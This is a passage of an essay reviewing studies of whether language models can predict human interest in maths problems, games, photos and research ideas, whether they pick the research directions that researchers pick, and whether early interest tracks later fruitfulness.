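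This calculation is rough because it treats raters as interchangeable and because the ceiling's wide confidence interval makes every number in it uncertain. The 0.78 is also the best of 12 scores on only 18 problems, so it is partly luck. But even the weakest model in the study seems to have predicted the group's average interest better than a single participant did.

### Spread, difficulty and reasons

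To compare the full spread of ratings and not only the averages, Mishra and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance. For two sets of n ratings, it is enough to sort both sets and average the gaps between the ratings in matching positions:

W = (1/n) × Σ |a₍ᵢ₎ − b₍ᵢ₎|

Suppose five people rate a problem 20 and five rate it 80, and a model rates it 50 ten times. The model's average is right, but its ratings are 30 points away from every person's.

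The table gives this distance for some of the models, along with the R² between a judge's own ratings of interest and of difficulty.

| Judge | Distance from people's ratings of interest | R² between own interest and difficulty ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People | 9.5 (one half against the other) | 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.4 | 0.41 |
| Mistral 24B | 15.6 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.4 | 0.90 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 21.1 | 0.62 |
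| GPT-5 | 21.2 | 0.86 |
| o3 | 21.9 | 0.96 |

Only Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, came close to the spread of human ratings, and some of that match was probably due to randomness. When the researchers lowered its temperature from 1.0 to 0.3, its distance from the human ratings rose from 12.4 to 19.0. The distance also grows if a model rates everything too high or too low, so a large distance alone doesn't show that the model's ratings are too narrow.

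The method may have underestimated the newer models. Mishra and colleagues asked each model for its own rating 20 times and treated the answers as a population. This method, called emulation, was usually the weaker one for post-trained models in tests by Grief-Albert and colleagues. GPT-5 might be able to predict that people would disagree about a problem and still give it the same rating every time.

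Mixing models brought them much closer to people. The researchers tried every combination of two or more of the 12 models, just over 4,000 in all, and the best was the three Mistral models with OpenAI's o3. Its distance from people was 9.07, slightly less than the distance between two halves of the participants. When they chose the combination using some of the problems and tested it on the rest, the distance was still 9.13. The held-out problems may not have been entirely new, though, since each contest problem had a very similar one among the 18. Combining o3 with GPT-5 gave a distance of 20.6, so the benefit depends on choosing models that disagree.

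The link with difficulty is a more serious problem for a search. The R² between interest and difficulty was 0.47 for an average participant, with wide variation between people, and about 0.9 for the reasoning models. Part of this gap could be an artefact, because averaging a model's 20 answers removes noise that remains in a single person's ratings. But the reasoning models seem to treat a harder problem as almost automatically more interesting. They also wrote shorter chains of thought about the contest problems they later rated as dull. A search that used these models as judges would tend to drift towards hard tasks, many of which are tedious, such as multiplying two 12-digit numbers by hand.

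Mishra and colleagues also wanted to know whether models and people find problems interesting for the same reasons. They surveyed 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Each rated four problems from past Olympiad shortlists, but most problems received only one or two ratings, too few for a comparison with models. The competitors also said how important 11 possible reasons were to them in general, such as an elegant solution, a surprising result or ideas that help with other problems. The researchers asked each model the same questions about these reasons 50 times.

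The competitors' answers to each question ranged from "not important" to "very important". Most models chose only one or two of the options across all 50 attempts, and only Mistral 7B and Mistral 24B reproduced the competitors' pattern of answers well.

The three most common reasons competitors gave for their ratings of particular problems were that the statement was simple and elegant, that the solution needed no sophisticated techniques, and that the solution was elegant. Surprise, which Davis would have put first, was not among them. However, competitors could read the solution before rating the problem, and a judge choosing what to try next can't do that.

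### Problems written by models

In an open-ended search, the judge mostly evaluates candidates that no person wrote, so the researchers' smallest experiment may be the most relevant. They asked Mistral 7B, Qwen 235B Thinking and o3 for 30 interesting contest problems each. They removed 12 that had no answer or made no sense, all from Mistral 7B, and showed 24 of the others to 30 new participants, with 15 rating each problem. The participants did not know a model had written the problems.

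The average ratings were 59 for Mistral 7B's problems, 62 for o3's and 63 for Qwen's, too close to tell apart. Ratings varied more between individual problems, with averages from 44 to 83. The highest-rated problem asked how many four-digit numbers have the same digit sum in their odd positions as in their even ones.

The models were much worse at predicting these ratings than those of the contest problems. The best, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, reached a correlation of 0.34 with people's ratings (R² of about 0.11), which could be chance (p = 0.109). Models that had agreed with people about the contest problems did worse here, if anything, though that difference could also be chance.

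Mishra and colleagues suggest that model-written problems are a different kind of problem, since they separate from the human-written ones on a map of the texts' embeddings. The cause could also be that all 24 problems were meant to be interesting, with none as trivial as 28 + 13, which left less variation to predict, or that each had half as many raters. The experiment can't separate these causes. Still, the result is a reason to distrust a judge's scores on human-written problems if the judge will work in a system like OMNI-EPIC, where a language model writes nearly every task.

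### Research ideas at the Max Planck Society

Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, asked senior scientists about possible projects. A later revision of the study added ideas from newer models.

They define an interesting proposal as one that attracts "sufficient curiosity and epistemic attention to merit further thought, discussion, or exploration". They note that an idea can be novel but too obscure to engage anyone, important but obvious, or interesting but impractical. The definition deliberately covers only stated interest, so a high rating doesn't mean that the scientist would start the project or spend money on it.

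The SciMuse system suggests collaborations between two researchers. It uses a network of 123,128 scientific concepts, in which two concepts are linked if they appear together in the title or abstract of any of 58 million papers. GPT-4 received the titles of both researchers' recent papers and usually a pair of concepts, one from each researcher's work. It proposed several ways to combine them, criticised its own proposals over three rounds, and wrote up a project.

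Gu and Krenn invited 267 research group leaders from the Max Planck Society, a German research organisation, and 110 took part, all but six from natural science institutes. Each was offered 48 ideas written for them, and together they rated 4,451 ideas from 1 ("not interesting") to 5 ("very interesting").

The average rating was 2.40. The most common rating was 1, which 37% of the ideas received, but 24.9% received a 4 or 5. It's hard to say whether that share is high, because few scientists record how often their colleagues' suggestions interest them. The volunteers may also have been unusually curious about AI.

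For comparison, Gu and Krenn asked seven experienced PhD students to write ideas for six of the group leaders, all in fields related to physics. The students received the same kind of information as the model, but had ten minutes per idea and no internet. The group leaders didn't know where each idea came from. They rated the 148 student ideas 2.47 on average, 100 ideas from GPT-4 2.50, and 160 from GPT-5.2 2.58. They gave a 4 or 5 to 29% of the student ideas, 25% of the GPT-4 ideas and 33% of the GPT-5.2 ideas.

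None of these differences is statistically significant. With standard errors of 0.11 to 0.13, the study could easily have missed a real gap of a quarter of a point. Ten minutes is also very little time to come up with a research idea, which puts the students at a disadvantage but not a model with broad knowledge. The result suggests that GPT-5.2 can interest a physicist about as often as a hurried student can.

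Direct comparisons showed clearer progress. In a small test, three group leaders preferred GPT-4o's idea to GPT-4's in 61% of 180 pairs and GPT-4's in 31%. Ratings from 1 to 5 may be too coarse to show such a preference, since both ideas in a pair can deserve a 2.

Gu and Krenn also compared three ways of choosing the concepts. Ideas averaged 2.35 when another program picked pairs likely to be highly cited, 2.45 when pairs were picked at random, and 2.41 when GPT-4 was given only the paper titles. The scientists were slightly less interested in ideas from the pairs with high predicted citations than in those from random pairs, a difference of 1.94 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. They also tended to be less interested in ideas built on heavily cited, well-connected concepts, the same concepts that raised the predicted citations. This is weak evidence that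 what interests experts differs from what many people will cite.

The scientists also tended to give lower ratings when the proposed collaborator's field was further from their own. Gu and Krenn can't tell whether the scientists dislike distant collaborations or prefer ideas that bear on their own work. The second explanation would fit the finding by Dukes and colleagues that relevance to a person's goals predicts interest.

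### Ranking ideas for one person

Gu and Krenn then tested whether a model could predict the ratings. They showed GPT-4o two ideas at a time, along with the titles of recent papers by the scientist who had rated each one, and asked which idea had probably received the higher rating. They used tens of thousands of these comparisons to rank 2,996 ideas with the Elo system, which rates chess players by their wins and losses. The model never saw any human ratings.

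For comparison, the researchers trained a small neural network on about three-quarters of the ratings. Its input for each idea was 25 numbers describing the idea's two concepts, such as how many other concepts each was linked to, and did not include the idea's text.

The table shows how well each method picked out the ideas that scientists rated 4 or 5. The AUC is the chance that a method ranks a random idea from this group above a random idea from the rest.

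| Method | AUC | Top choice rated 4 or 5 | Top five rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 50% | 24% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.4% | 44% | 41% |
| Neural network trained on ratings | 63.2% | 51% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 67.4% | 46% | 46% |

GPT-4o, without any training on ratings, ranked the whole list better than the trained network did. The network did slightly better at the top of the list, where a user would look, but the difference is within the margin of error. Either method nearly doubled the chance that a suggestion would interest the scientist. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o suggests that later models might do better.

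The tasks were very different, which may help explain why an AUC of 67% looks poor next to the R² of 0.78 for mathematics problems. Mishra and colleagues' models had to predict an average over about 30 people, in which individual quirks mostly cancel out. GPT-4o had to predict one scientist's rating of one idea. It also had to compare ideas rated by different people. Some people give a 4 readily and others hardly ever do, and a list of paper titles doesn't reveal which kind of rater someone is.

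Gu and Krenn showed each idea to only one scientist, partly to avoid giving away something potentially valuable. As a result, there is no way to calculate a noise ceiling, and nobody knows how well a close colleague of the scientist would have done at the same task.

### Board games and photographs

A model may have seen contest problems during training, along with people's opinions of them. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) largely avoided this problem by using 121 board games, most of them newly invented variants of tic-tac-toe. More than 450 people took part, and about 20 rated each game on how much fun it would be, before anyone had played it. Several of the researchers also worked on the mathematics study.

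Models that answered immediately matched people's ratings poorly. Reasoning first helped, but unevenly, and more advanced models were not reliably closer to people. For some games, one group of people expected to have fun and another did not, and most models missed this split.

The models' written reasoning hints at why. In games too, they paid a lot of attention to difficulty. They discussed how challenging a game was in 96% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, and how much strategy it offered in 98% to 100%. They discussed less often whether the game was fair to both players (48% to 86%), how long it would last (53% to 91%) and whether it was new (48% to 74%).

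The people and models also predicted who would win each game, and here greater ability eventually made models match people less well. The predictions of o3 were closer to people's than those of earlier OpenAI models, but GPT-5's were further away again because it was better at working out the result of perfect play. In games where the researchers could calculate that result, its R² with GPT-5's predictions was 0.82, compared with 0.71 for o3's and 0.62 for people's. Something similar could happen with interest, since a model that can immediately work out how a game must end may misjudge how entertaining it is to someone who can't.

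With photographs, the wording of the question made the biggest difference. In *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, Abdullahu and Grabner (2025) asked five online workers whether each of 1,000 Flickr pictures was interesting. The workers almost always said yes, and so did GPT-4o, so the researchers showed pairs of pictures and asked which was more interesting.

GPT-4o chose the same picture as the majority of workers in 66% of pairs. It agreed with them in 74% of the pairs where at least four of the five workers made the same choice, and in 57% of the closer ones, where random guessing would score 50%. Two simpler methods did almost as well on the clearer pairs. A program trained on which pictures Flickr users had marked as favourites reached 70%, and choosing the picture with more comments reached 68%.

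Even 66% somewhat overstates the agreement, because the researchers left out the 36% of original pairs in which GPT-4o picked whichever picture came second, even after they swapped the order. Counting those pairs as coin tosses would bring agreement down to about 60%. Mishra and colleagues and Gu and Krenn didn't have this exact problem, but a developer who asks a model to compare two tasks should ask twice, reversing the order the second time.

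Abdullahu and Grabner also told GPT-4o to answer as a man or a woman, from Africa or North America, in one of two age groups. On the 116 pairs that passed the order checks, it gave the same answers for all eight combinations. People's answers varied much more, with at least two of the five workers dissenting on 44% of the pairs.

### What an average leaves out

The Spearman–Brown formula also shows that a model can match a group's average ratings very closely and still predict most members' ratings poorly. If the ratings of two participants in the mathematics study correlate at about 0.27, then a model that captured the group's taste perfectly would explain about 92% of the variation in the average of 30 people, but only about 27% of the variation in one person's ratings.

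How much this matters depends on how the judgement is used. A teacher choosing one problem for a class of 30 wants the one that will interest the students most on average. Average ratings are also good enough for discarding obviously dull items, which mattered most in Lenat's experiments with AM, because nearly everyone agrees that 28 + 13 is dull. For these uses the evidence is fairly encouraging, at least for items written by people.

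The average is a worse guide to research, where an idea needs only one group willing to work on it. Suppose nine of ten group leaders rate a proposal 1 and the tenth rates it 5. Its average of 1.4 is far below the 2.40 average for SciMuse's ideas, so a judge that perfectly learned the average taste would discard it. But the tenth scientist might have the right equipment and a student available to do the work. She might also be the only one who understood the proposal, or the only one who missed its flaw, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

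Models also seem to be weakest in such cases. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected ratings of chatbot answers from 25 people per item. Language models matched the human ratings less well where people's preferences diverged, even when the answers were of similar overall quality. The raters judged quality, not interest, but the images study found the same drop. Some drop is unavoidable, since a narrow majority among five people can easily go the other way with five others. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute the first paper's better-known claim that models' answers to open-ended questions are all alike, but their critique does not cover these ratings.

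A developer could ask a model to predict a particular person's interest, rather than average interest, by describing that person's work. Gu and Krenn did this with paper titles, and GPT-4o beat chance, but measuring how much the titles contributed would require a second run without them.

It is still an open question whether experts' disagreements are predictable at all. Answering it would require ratings of many ideas, each by several experts in the field, preferably more than once so that changes in a rater's mood aren't mistaken for differences in taste. Mishra and colleagues had many raters but few problems and no experts, while Gu and Krenn had experts and thousands of ideas but only one rater per idea.

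## Whether models choose the work that researchers choose

A group leader can rate ten proposals 5 out of 5 in an afternoon and lose nothing by it. If she starts work on one of them, she commits months of a student's time and has to turn down most of the others. A model that predicts her choices therefore has to account for more than what interests her.

Researchers' choices are easier to collect than ratings because every published paper shows a project that someone chose. But the published record leaves out the projects that researchers considered and dropped.

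AI companies seem to leave decisions about what to research to people. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites an early 2026 risk assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR examined agents (here, language models that search, write code and run experiments on their own) inside four leading AI companies and found no evidence that any of the companies relied on them to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

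### The authors' own next step

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, tested whether models pick the direction that a paper's authors recommend for future work. They began with 41 machine-learning papers from December 2025 to February 2026, all newer than the models' stated training data, and kept 19. Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted each paper's goal, main results and suggestions for future work, and rewrote each suggestion as one plain sentence. The researchers then paired these suggestions with alternatives from similar papers, which produced 80 pairs. Each alternative had to be about as long as the original suggestion, clearly different from it, and plausible as a next step.

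One of the papers describes a program trained to answer questions by searching the biomedical literature. The model reads the results and chooses between giving the program tools that scientists use, such as one for following citations, and letting human experts approve or redirect the program's decisions. The authors had suggested the tools.

The order of the options affected some models' answers, as it did for GPT-4o with the photographs. In a pilot with three options, Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with the authors 43% of the time when their suggestion came first and 71% when it came last. So in the main test the researchers used two options and asked about each pair once in each order. A model that guesses at random would pick the authors' direction both times in 25% of pairs, pick the alternative both times in 25%, and change its answer in the other 50%.

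The table gives the results in percent. The last column is the first column plus half of the changed answers, which equals the share of all single choices that went to the authors' direction.

| Model | Authors' direction both times | Alternative both times | Changed with the order | Authors' direction, per single choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.5 | 15.0 | 17.5 | 76 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5 | 23.8 | 13.8 | 69 |
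| GPT-5.2 Pro | 57.5 | 30.0 | 12.5 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0 | 26.2 | 18.8 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.0 | 21.2 | 28.7 | 64 |
| Qwen3 Max Thinking | 50.0 | 23.8 | 26.2 | 63 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.0 | 36.2 | 13.8 | 57 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.0 | 35.0 | 20.0 | 55 |
| Random guessing | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 |

All eight models agreed with the authors more often than chance, but they firmly preferred the alternative in 15.0% to 36.2% of pairs. With 80 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the ranking of the models is rough.

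A program that always picked the option closer in meaning to the project description would have done better than the models, agreeing with the authors in 64 of the 80 pairs, or 80% of the time. This comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the authors' suggestion comes from the same paper as the description and shares its vocabulary. The rule relies on how the researchers built the test and would not help a program choose between two ideas of its own. But because such a simple rule does so well, a high score from a model would not have been strong evidence of taste.

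The models were not following that rule. In about 77% of their firm disagreements, the authors' suggestion was the more similar one, which is close to the rate across all pairs.

### What the models preferred

Trehan and Chopra sorted the directions into five kinds: new methods, data and tools, wider tests of an existing method, practical applications, and explanations of why something works. The eight models produced 169 firm disagreements with the authors. In 55 of them, the model chose data and tools where the authors chose a new method, or the reverse, in nearly equal numbers. In 35 others, the model chose wider testing where the authors chose a new method or an application, and no model did the opposite. Trehan and Chopra warn that their counts don't account for how often each kind of option was available.

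In one case, the authors had found an efficient way to adapt a model to new tasks and wanted to build it into existing software. GPT-5.2 Pro rejected this as engineering and chose to test whether the method generalises. Gemini 3 Pro made the same choice as the authors because deployment would show that the method was useful. Both choices are defensible, though wider testing is a safe recommendation for almost any project.

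The question asked which direction the project *should* pursue, so a model might know what the authors wanted and still disagree. To check this, the researchers took the pairs on which seven models had firmly disagreed with the authors and asked the models to predict the authors' choice instead. The models stuck with the alternative in 73% of cases and switched to the authors' direction in 7%. In the other 20%, their answer became dependent on the order of the two directions. GPT-5.2 Pro switched most, in 5 of its 24 cases. Most of the disagreements therefore look like failures to predict the authors' choice as well as differences of opinion. The researchers did not repeat the pairs on which the models had already agreed with the authors, so they can't tell whether the new wording improved the models' predictions overall.

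One of the switches shows that the same context can support different choices. A paper describes a team of AI agents that sends each job to the right agent 90% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 first recommended work on long tasks, because at that rate the team has only about a 35% chance of getting ten steps in a row right. When asked to predict the authors' choice, it correctly picked better software for coordinating the agents, and pointed out that the weakest agent received the right jobs only 75% of the time.

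Trehan and Chopra also ran a pilot in which ten people made 95 choices across 23 of the pairs. They picked the authors' direction in 58, or 61.1%. The comparable figure for the models is their 64% average in the last column of the table. The models' range of 45.0% to 67.5% is not comparable because the people saw each pair in only one order, so guessing would have given them 50% instead of 25%.

Even that comparison is rough. The researchers had filtered the 23 pairs, and participants could answer as few questions as they liked. Six of the ten had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, and the median experience in machine learning was three years. The pilot suggests that models and outsiders with some background agree with authors at about the same, fairly low rate.

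Authors can also recommend a direction in a future-work section without committing to work on it, and some probably list things they have decided to leave to others. The study therefore measures something between stated interest and pursuit. Testing pursuit itself requires looking at the work people went on to do.

### Comparing proposals with a year of papers

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared research proposals written by language models with papers published between January and August 2026 in each of four fields: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (programs that learn to simulate an environment) and automated research. To write the proposals, language-model agents searched a fixed collection of 30,000 to 95,000 papers per field, all published by the end of 2025. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in all.

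The first comparison, citation matching, is based on the sources that proposals and published papers cite. The overlap between two documents is the number of sources cited by both, divided by the number cited by at least one. Suppose a field published two papers in 2026, one citing A, B, C and D and the other citing E, F and G. A model writes two proposals, the first citing C, D and X and the second citing B, C and D. The first proposal's overlap with the first paper is 2/5 = 0.4, and the second proposal's is 3/4 = 0.75. Neither proposal cites any of the second paper's sources.

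The score combines two averages. One is each proposal's overlap with its closest paper, (0.4 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.575. The other is each paper's overlap with its closest proposal, (0.75 + 0) / 2 = 0.375. Their harmonic mean is

2 × 0.575 × 0.375 / (0.575 + 0.375) ≈ 0.45

The harmonic mean is low unless both averages are high, so a model can't score well by repeating one popular proposal.

To match ideas, a language model summarises each abstract under five headings: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. For every 2026 paper, a program finds the five proposals with the most similar text, and a second language model judges, heading by heading, whether any of them agrees with the paper. On a sample of 40 pairs, this judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 70% to 88% of cases, depending on the heading.

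Agreement on a rare point counts for more. If a share p of human papers agree with some other human paper on a heading, that heading has the weight

w = −log₂ p

In machine learning systems, 28% of papers share their problem with another 2026 paper and 43% their motivation, but only 4% share their approach and 7% their plan. Attributes that fewer papers share get more weight: about 1.8 for problem, 1.2 for motivation, 4.6 for approach and 3.8 for plan. The type of contribution gets almost no weight because most papers share it. A paper therefore contributes only about a quarter of a full match if some proposal has the same problem and motivation but none has the same approach or plan.

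Two researchers in the same field rarely write the same paper, so a score near 100% is unrealistic. Zhong and colleagues calculated a "human level" by scoring the 2026 papers against one another, which gave 16% to 21% for citations and 11% to 14% for ideas.

The models reached about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas. No model reached half the human level in any field. They came closest in automated research, the smallest field, and were furthest behind in the two largest.

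### More context and more proposals

In the basic setting, an agent was told only that it was a researcher in the field. In the other three, it received a research topic, a list of the field's most common tasks and methods with their shares of recent papers, or a topic and access to proposals that earlier agents had written. The proposals' variety of citations differed about threefold between settings, but their match with human papers changed little. The list of common tasks and methods, which gave the fullest view of the field, produced the lowest citation match in 19 of 24 comparisons.

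The human level also benefits from a larger pool of possible matches. Each 2026 paper could be matched with any of up to 5,187 others, whereas a model usually had 300 proposals. The researchers therefore had two of the models write as many proposals as there were papers, 3.8 to 17 times more than before. The scores rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level, so pool size explains only a small part of the gap.

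The models' proposals differ from researchers' work mostly in how they would tackle a problem. In automated research, one model's proposals covered tasks that make up about 95% of the work in the human papers, and methods that make up about 91%. But they covered only about half of the combinations of task and method, even though each proposal covered more combinations than a typical paper. In machine learning systems, the same model's proposals matched the problem in 1% to 2% of human papers and the plan in almost none.

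One of the problems concerns models that consist of many components, called experts, and load only a few of them at a time. Loading them is slow. A team in 2026 retrained the part of the model that picks the experts, so that it favours those already in memory. One proposal from a Qwen model was to leave the network unchanged and predict which experts it would need, to load them early. Another matched the team's solution. Both approaches are reasonable, and the problem as stated gives no reason to prefer either.

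Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, also found that models and researchers propose different kinds of ideas. For each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, they identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably led to it, then asked nine models for a new idea based on the same earlier papers. Only 12.1% of the human ideas started from a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas. Combining or unifying existing methods was the main contribution of 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models'.

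Part of this difference probably comes from the prompt, which told the models to find gaps across the papers they were given. Someone who receives six abstracts and this instruction will look for ways to connect them. The human authors had no such instruction, and they knew much more than what was in six abstracts. The comparison would be fairer if researchers had received the same abstracts and prompt.

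### Models from before and after the cutoff

Training data from 2026 may include some of the papers that the models are supposed to anticipate. Two of the six models in *IdeaTaste*, Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 4.5, were trained only on data from before 2026, and the other four came out between July and September 2026. If having the papers in the training data helped, the newer models should match more human ideas. They matched fewer (14% of the human level, against 26% for the older two), though they did slightly better on citations (28% against 22%).

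Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's training data end in March 2026, so Zhong and colleagues also compared its results on papers from January to March with those on later 2026 papers. Relative to the human level in each period, it matched the earlier ideas better in 9 of 16 comparisons, about what chance would give. So there is no sign that the models were reproducing papers they had seen.

The older models' better results are harder to explain. Llama 4 Scout matched the most ideas of the six models, yet human reviewers rated its proposals by far the lowest, giving them 13.5 out of 100 for soundness against an average of 38.5 across all the models. One possible explanation is that a vague proposal gives the judge less to disagree with. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* They gave models a field's literature up to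 a cutoff, asked for up to five ranked ideas, and checked these against later papers in 624 rounds across 52 topics. Qwen2.5, an older and smaller model, scored higher than GPT-4.1, and an assessment blind to the results found that its forecasts were broader. Li and colleagues could not determine how much of the advantage came from breadth, and they caution that a fulfilled forecast is not necessarily a precise one.

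If breadth does explain Llama's result, a model could score higher on these tests by being less specific. The differences between models in *IdeaTaste* may therefore mean little, although the gap between every model and the human papers is too large for breadth to explain. The tests left out OpenAI's models and the larger models from Anthropic and Google, so the strongest models of 2026 could do better.

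### What reviewers thought of the unmatched proposals

A proposal that matches no human paper could be a good idea that everyone missed. To test this, Zhong and colleagues asked eleven experienced reviewers to rate 192 documents, half of them proposals and half 2026 papers, without saying which were which. Half of the proposals matched a paper, half of the papers matched a proposal, and the rest had no match. Two reviewers rated each document on the usual conference criteria, feasibility, and likelihood of success. The table gives average scores out of 100.

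| Documents | Overall rating | Feasibility | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a matching proposal | 50.0 | 74.5 | 69.0 |
| Proposals with a matching paper | 39.2 | 66.2 | 54.2 |
| Papers with no counterpart | 49.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 |
| Proposals with no counterpart | 37.9 | 61.5 | 46.6 |

The proposals scored about 11 points lower than the papers overall, whether or not they had a counterpart. The gap in expected success was 15 points for matched documents and 26 for unmatched ones. The researchers conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities.

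That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. Reviewers gave the unmatched proposals nearly the same overall rating as the matched ones, 37.9 against 39.2. The main evidence that the unmatched proposals are weaker is a difference of about 8 points in expected success. That difference is between two groups of 48 documents with two reviews each, which is a small sample for a difference of that size.

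The published papers also had an advantage on these questions. Researchers had already done the work, so it was feasible, and reviewers could usually read in a paper's abstract that the method had worked, which they couldn't learn from a proposal. A proposed idea is also a first draft, whereas a published idea is what remained after researchers had tried and dropped others. A fairer test would compare the models' proposals with people's proposals, before anyone had done the experiments.

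The reviewers could also often tell the proposals from the papers, labelling 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, though they labelled 39% of the papers that way too. If they scored work more harshly when they thought a machine had written it, that explains some of the gap. Individual scores also varied considerably. One reviewer gave an unmatched proposal from Claude Haiku 4.5 a 75 overall and took it for a human paper. A real 2026 paper on sabotage by research agents got 25 overall and 0 for soundness from a reviewer who thought a machine had written it.

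### Whether matching rewards conformity

A benchmark that scores a model by its agreement with what researchers did next seems to reward proposing popular work, while an open-ended search is supposed to also find ideas that most researchers neglect. For example, a model that proposed building on Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's paper in 1936 would have matched almost nobody for decades.

*IdeaTaste* penalises originality less than one might expect. Idea matching measures only how much of the human work the proposals cover, so an unusual proposal lowers a model's score only by taking the place of a more conventional one that might have matched. Citation matching is stricter, because every proposal whose citations don't resemble any paper's lowers one of the two averages.

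In reply to the objection, Zhong and colleagues say they use "research taste" to describe what a community does, and accept that how closely a model matches it does not show whether the research is good. They argue that people decide which papers to release, so even a weak paper marks a direction that somebody thought worth pursuing, whether or not a model helped write it. They also cite the expert review as evidence that the models' departures from human research reflect more than a different preference.

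The first two replies are sound, and they make the benchmark a fair test of pursuit. But they also mean that a low score shows only that models choose differently. The researchers call the gap a deficit in taste, and that claim depends on the review, which has the weaknesses described above. The reviewers may also share the conformity, since they presumably learned what a promising project looks like from the same kind of published work. Gu and Krenn's group leaders tended to give lower ratings to ideas that involved fields far from their own.

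Trehan and Chopra avoid the problem by presenting their main results as agreement with the original authors rather than as accuracy, because their alternatives are real suggestions from other researchers and could be better than the original authors' own.

How much the objection matters to a developer depends on what the search is for. A model that matched the field's choices would be useful as a judge that keeps a research program within what the field considers sensible, but a perfect score on this test would be a bad sign if the developer wants ideas that the field would miss.

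### What the models could not know

Researchers choose work using information that no paper contains, such as which machine is free, what the last grant will pay for, which student can already do the analysis, and which experiment failed last spring. This could explain a large part of the gap in *IdeaTaste*, because the models were weakest on approaches and plans, and this information affects how someone tackles a problem more than which problem they notice.

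Researchers who wrote the 2026 papers could also read one another's work as it appeared, while the agents had only literature up to December 2025. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this and say that nobody can reconstruct what each author had read, so they treat the human level as a reference line, not as a result obtained under the same conditions. Research groups also tend to publish related papers in succession, which raises the agreement among human papers in a way no outsider could match.

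The missing months of literature are probably not the main cause. Most papers from January to March 2026 must have grown out of work done in 2025, so if recent reading mattered much, the agents should have come closer to the human level on these papers than on later ones. The researchers report both periods only for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which showed no clear difference on ideas and matched the later papers' citations better.

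Private knowledge is harder to rule out. The extra context that the researchers gave the agents was all public, so we can't infer from its failure to help whether knowing about budgets or failed experiments would have helped. *IdeaTaste* has no control group of experts from outside these projects who write proposals from the same frozen literature. If such a group also reached only a fifth of the human level on ideas, the models would be no worse than outside experts, as the pilot by Trehan and Chopra tentatively suggests.

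Some of the private knowledge may be recorded outside papers. *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (2026) describes ResearchTrails, a dataset that reconstructs researchers' decisions from the edit histories of their code on GitHub. The histories show how methods and experiments changed during a project, while a paper mostly presents the final version. The paper uses these histories as examples in prompts and as training data for predicting the next decision. But an edit history doesn't record why someone made a change or what they could afford.

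Another way to remove the difference in information is to let a model choose among its own ideas. Kanke gave six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments and ranked them by how much they deserved to be done. A separate agent then attempted all of them, and three models ranked the results by research value.

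The proposing model's first choice was the most valued experiment 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment it had written down first did about as well, with a difference of 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8 to 15). The two were the same experiment in 47% of cases, and the models tended to write the obvious experiments first. About 44% of all the experiments appeared on lists of follow-ups that models wrote after reading only the paper.

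Two of the models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, proposed two-thirds of the experiments that reviewers judged both non-obvious and more than a check of the original paper. The reviewers were also language models, and two of the three were among the models being tested, so the study can't show whether researchers would have made the same choices. The rankings also had no consequences, because every experiment ran. Kanke suggests giving a model a fixed budget to divide among its own experiments, and giving human researchers the same budget, so that both would have to give something up to pursue an idea.

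## Whether models can tell what will prove fruitful

In an open-ended search, a task is valuable mostly for what it later makes possible. A model that matches people's ratings and choices therefore helps the search only if people are fairly good at spotting which tasks will prove fruitful. The last premise in the argument for pretraining is that they are.

### The objection and the reply

Much of what people write about an idea dates from when it was new. A referee calls a result exciting, a journalist repeats the claim, and a colleague starts a project on it, all before anyone knows whether it will lead to anything. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what these people wrote, whether or not they turned out to be right. Better training, with a larger network or more text from the same people, would only make the model reproduce their opinions more accurately, including their errors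 about what matters.

A short formula gives the limit. Let s be people's stated interest in an idea, f its fruitfulness, and m the model's rating. If the model's rating contains no information about f beyond what s contains, and the relationships are linear, then

corr(m, f) = corr(m, s) × corr(s, f)

If people's interest correlates with fruitfulness at 0.3, a model that copies their interest perfectly also reaches 0.3, and one that correlates with their interest at 0.9 reaches 0.27. Averaging many people's judgments cancels out individual quirks but not mistakes that a whole field shares.

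The reply is that people keep writing after the results come in. Textbooks keep the ideas that worked and drop most of the others. Review articles, histories, obituaries and reference lists also show what later researchers found useful. The training data of a model built today includes both early reactions and later verdicts, for far more ideas than any one scientist could follow. The model might learn patterns that people missed at the time, for instance that a reusable dataset such as Zachary's can stay useful longer than a startling claim. Its ratings would then contain information about fruitfulness that early interest lacks, and the limit would no longer apply.

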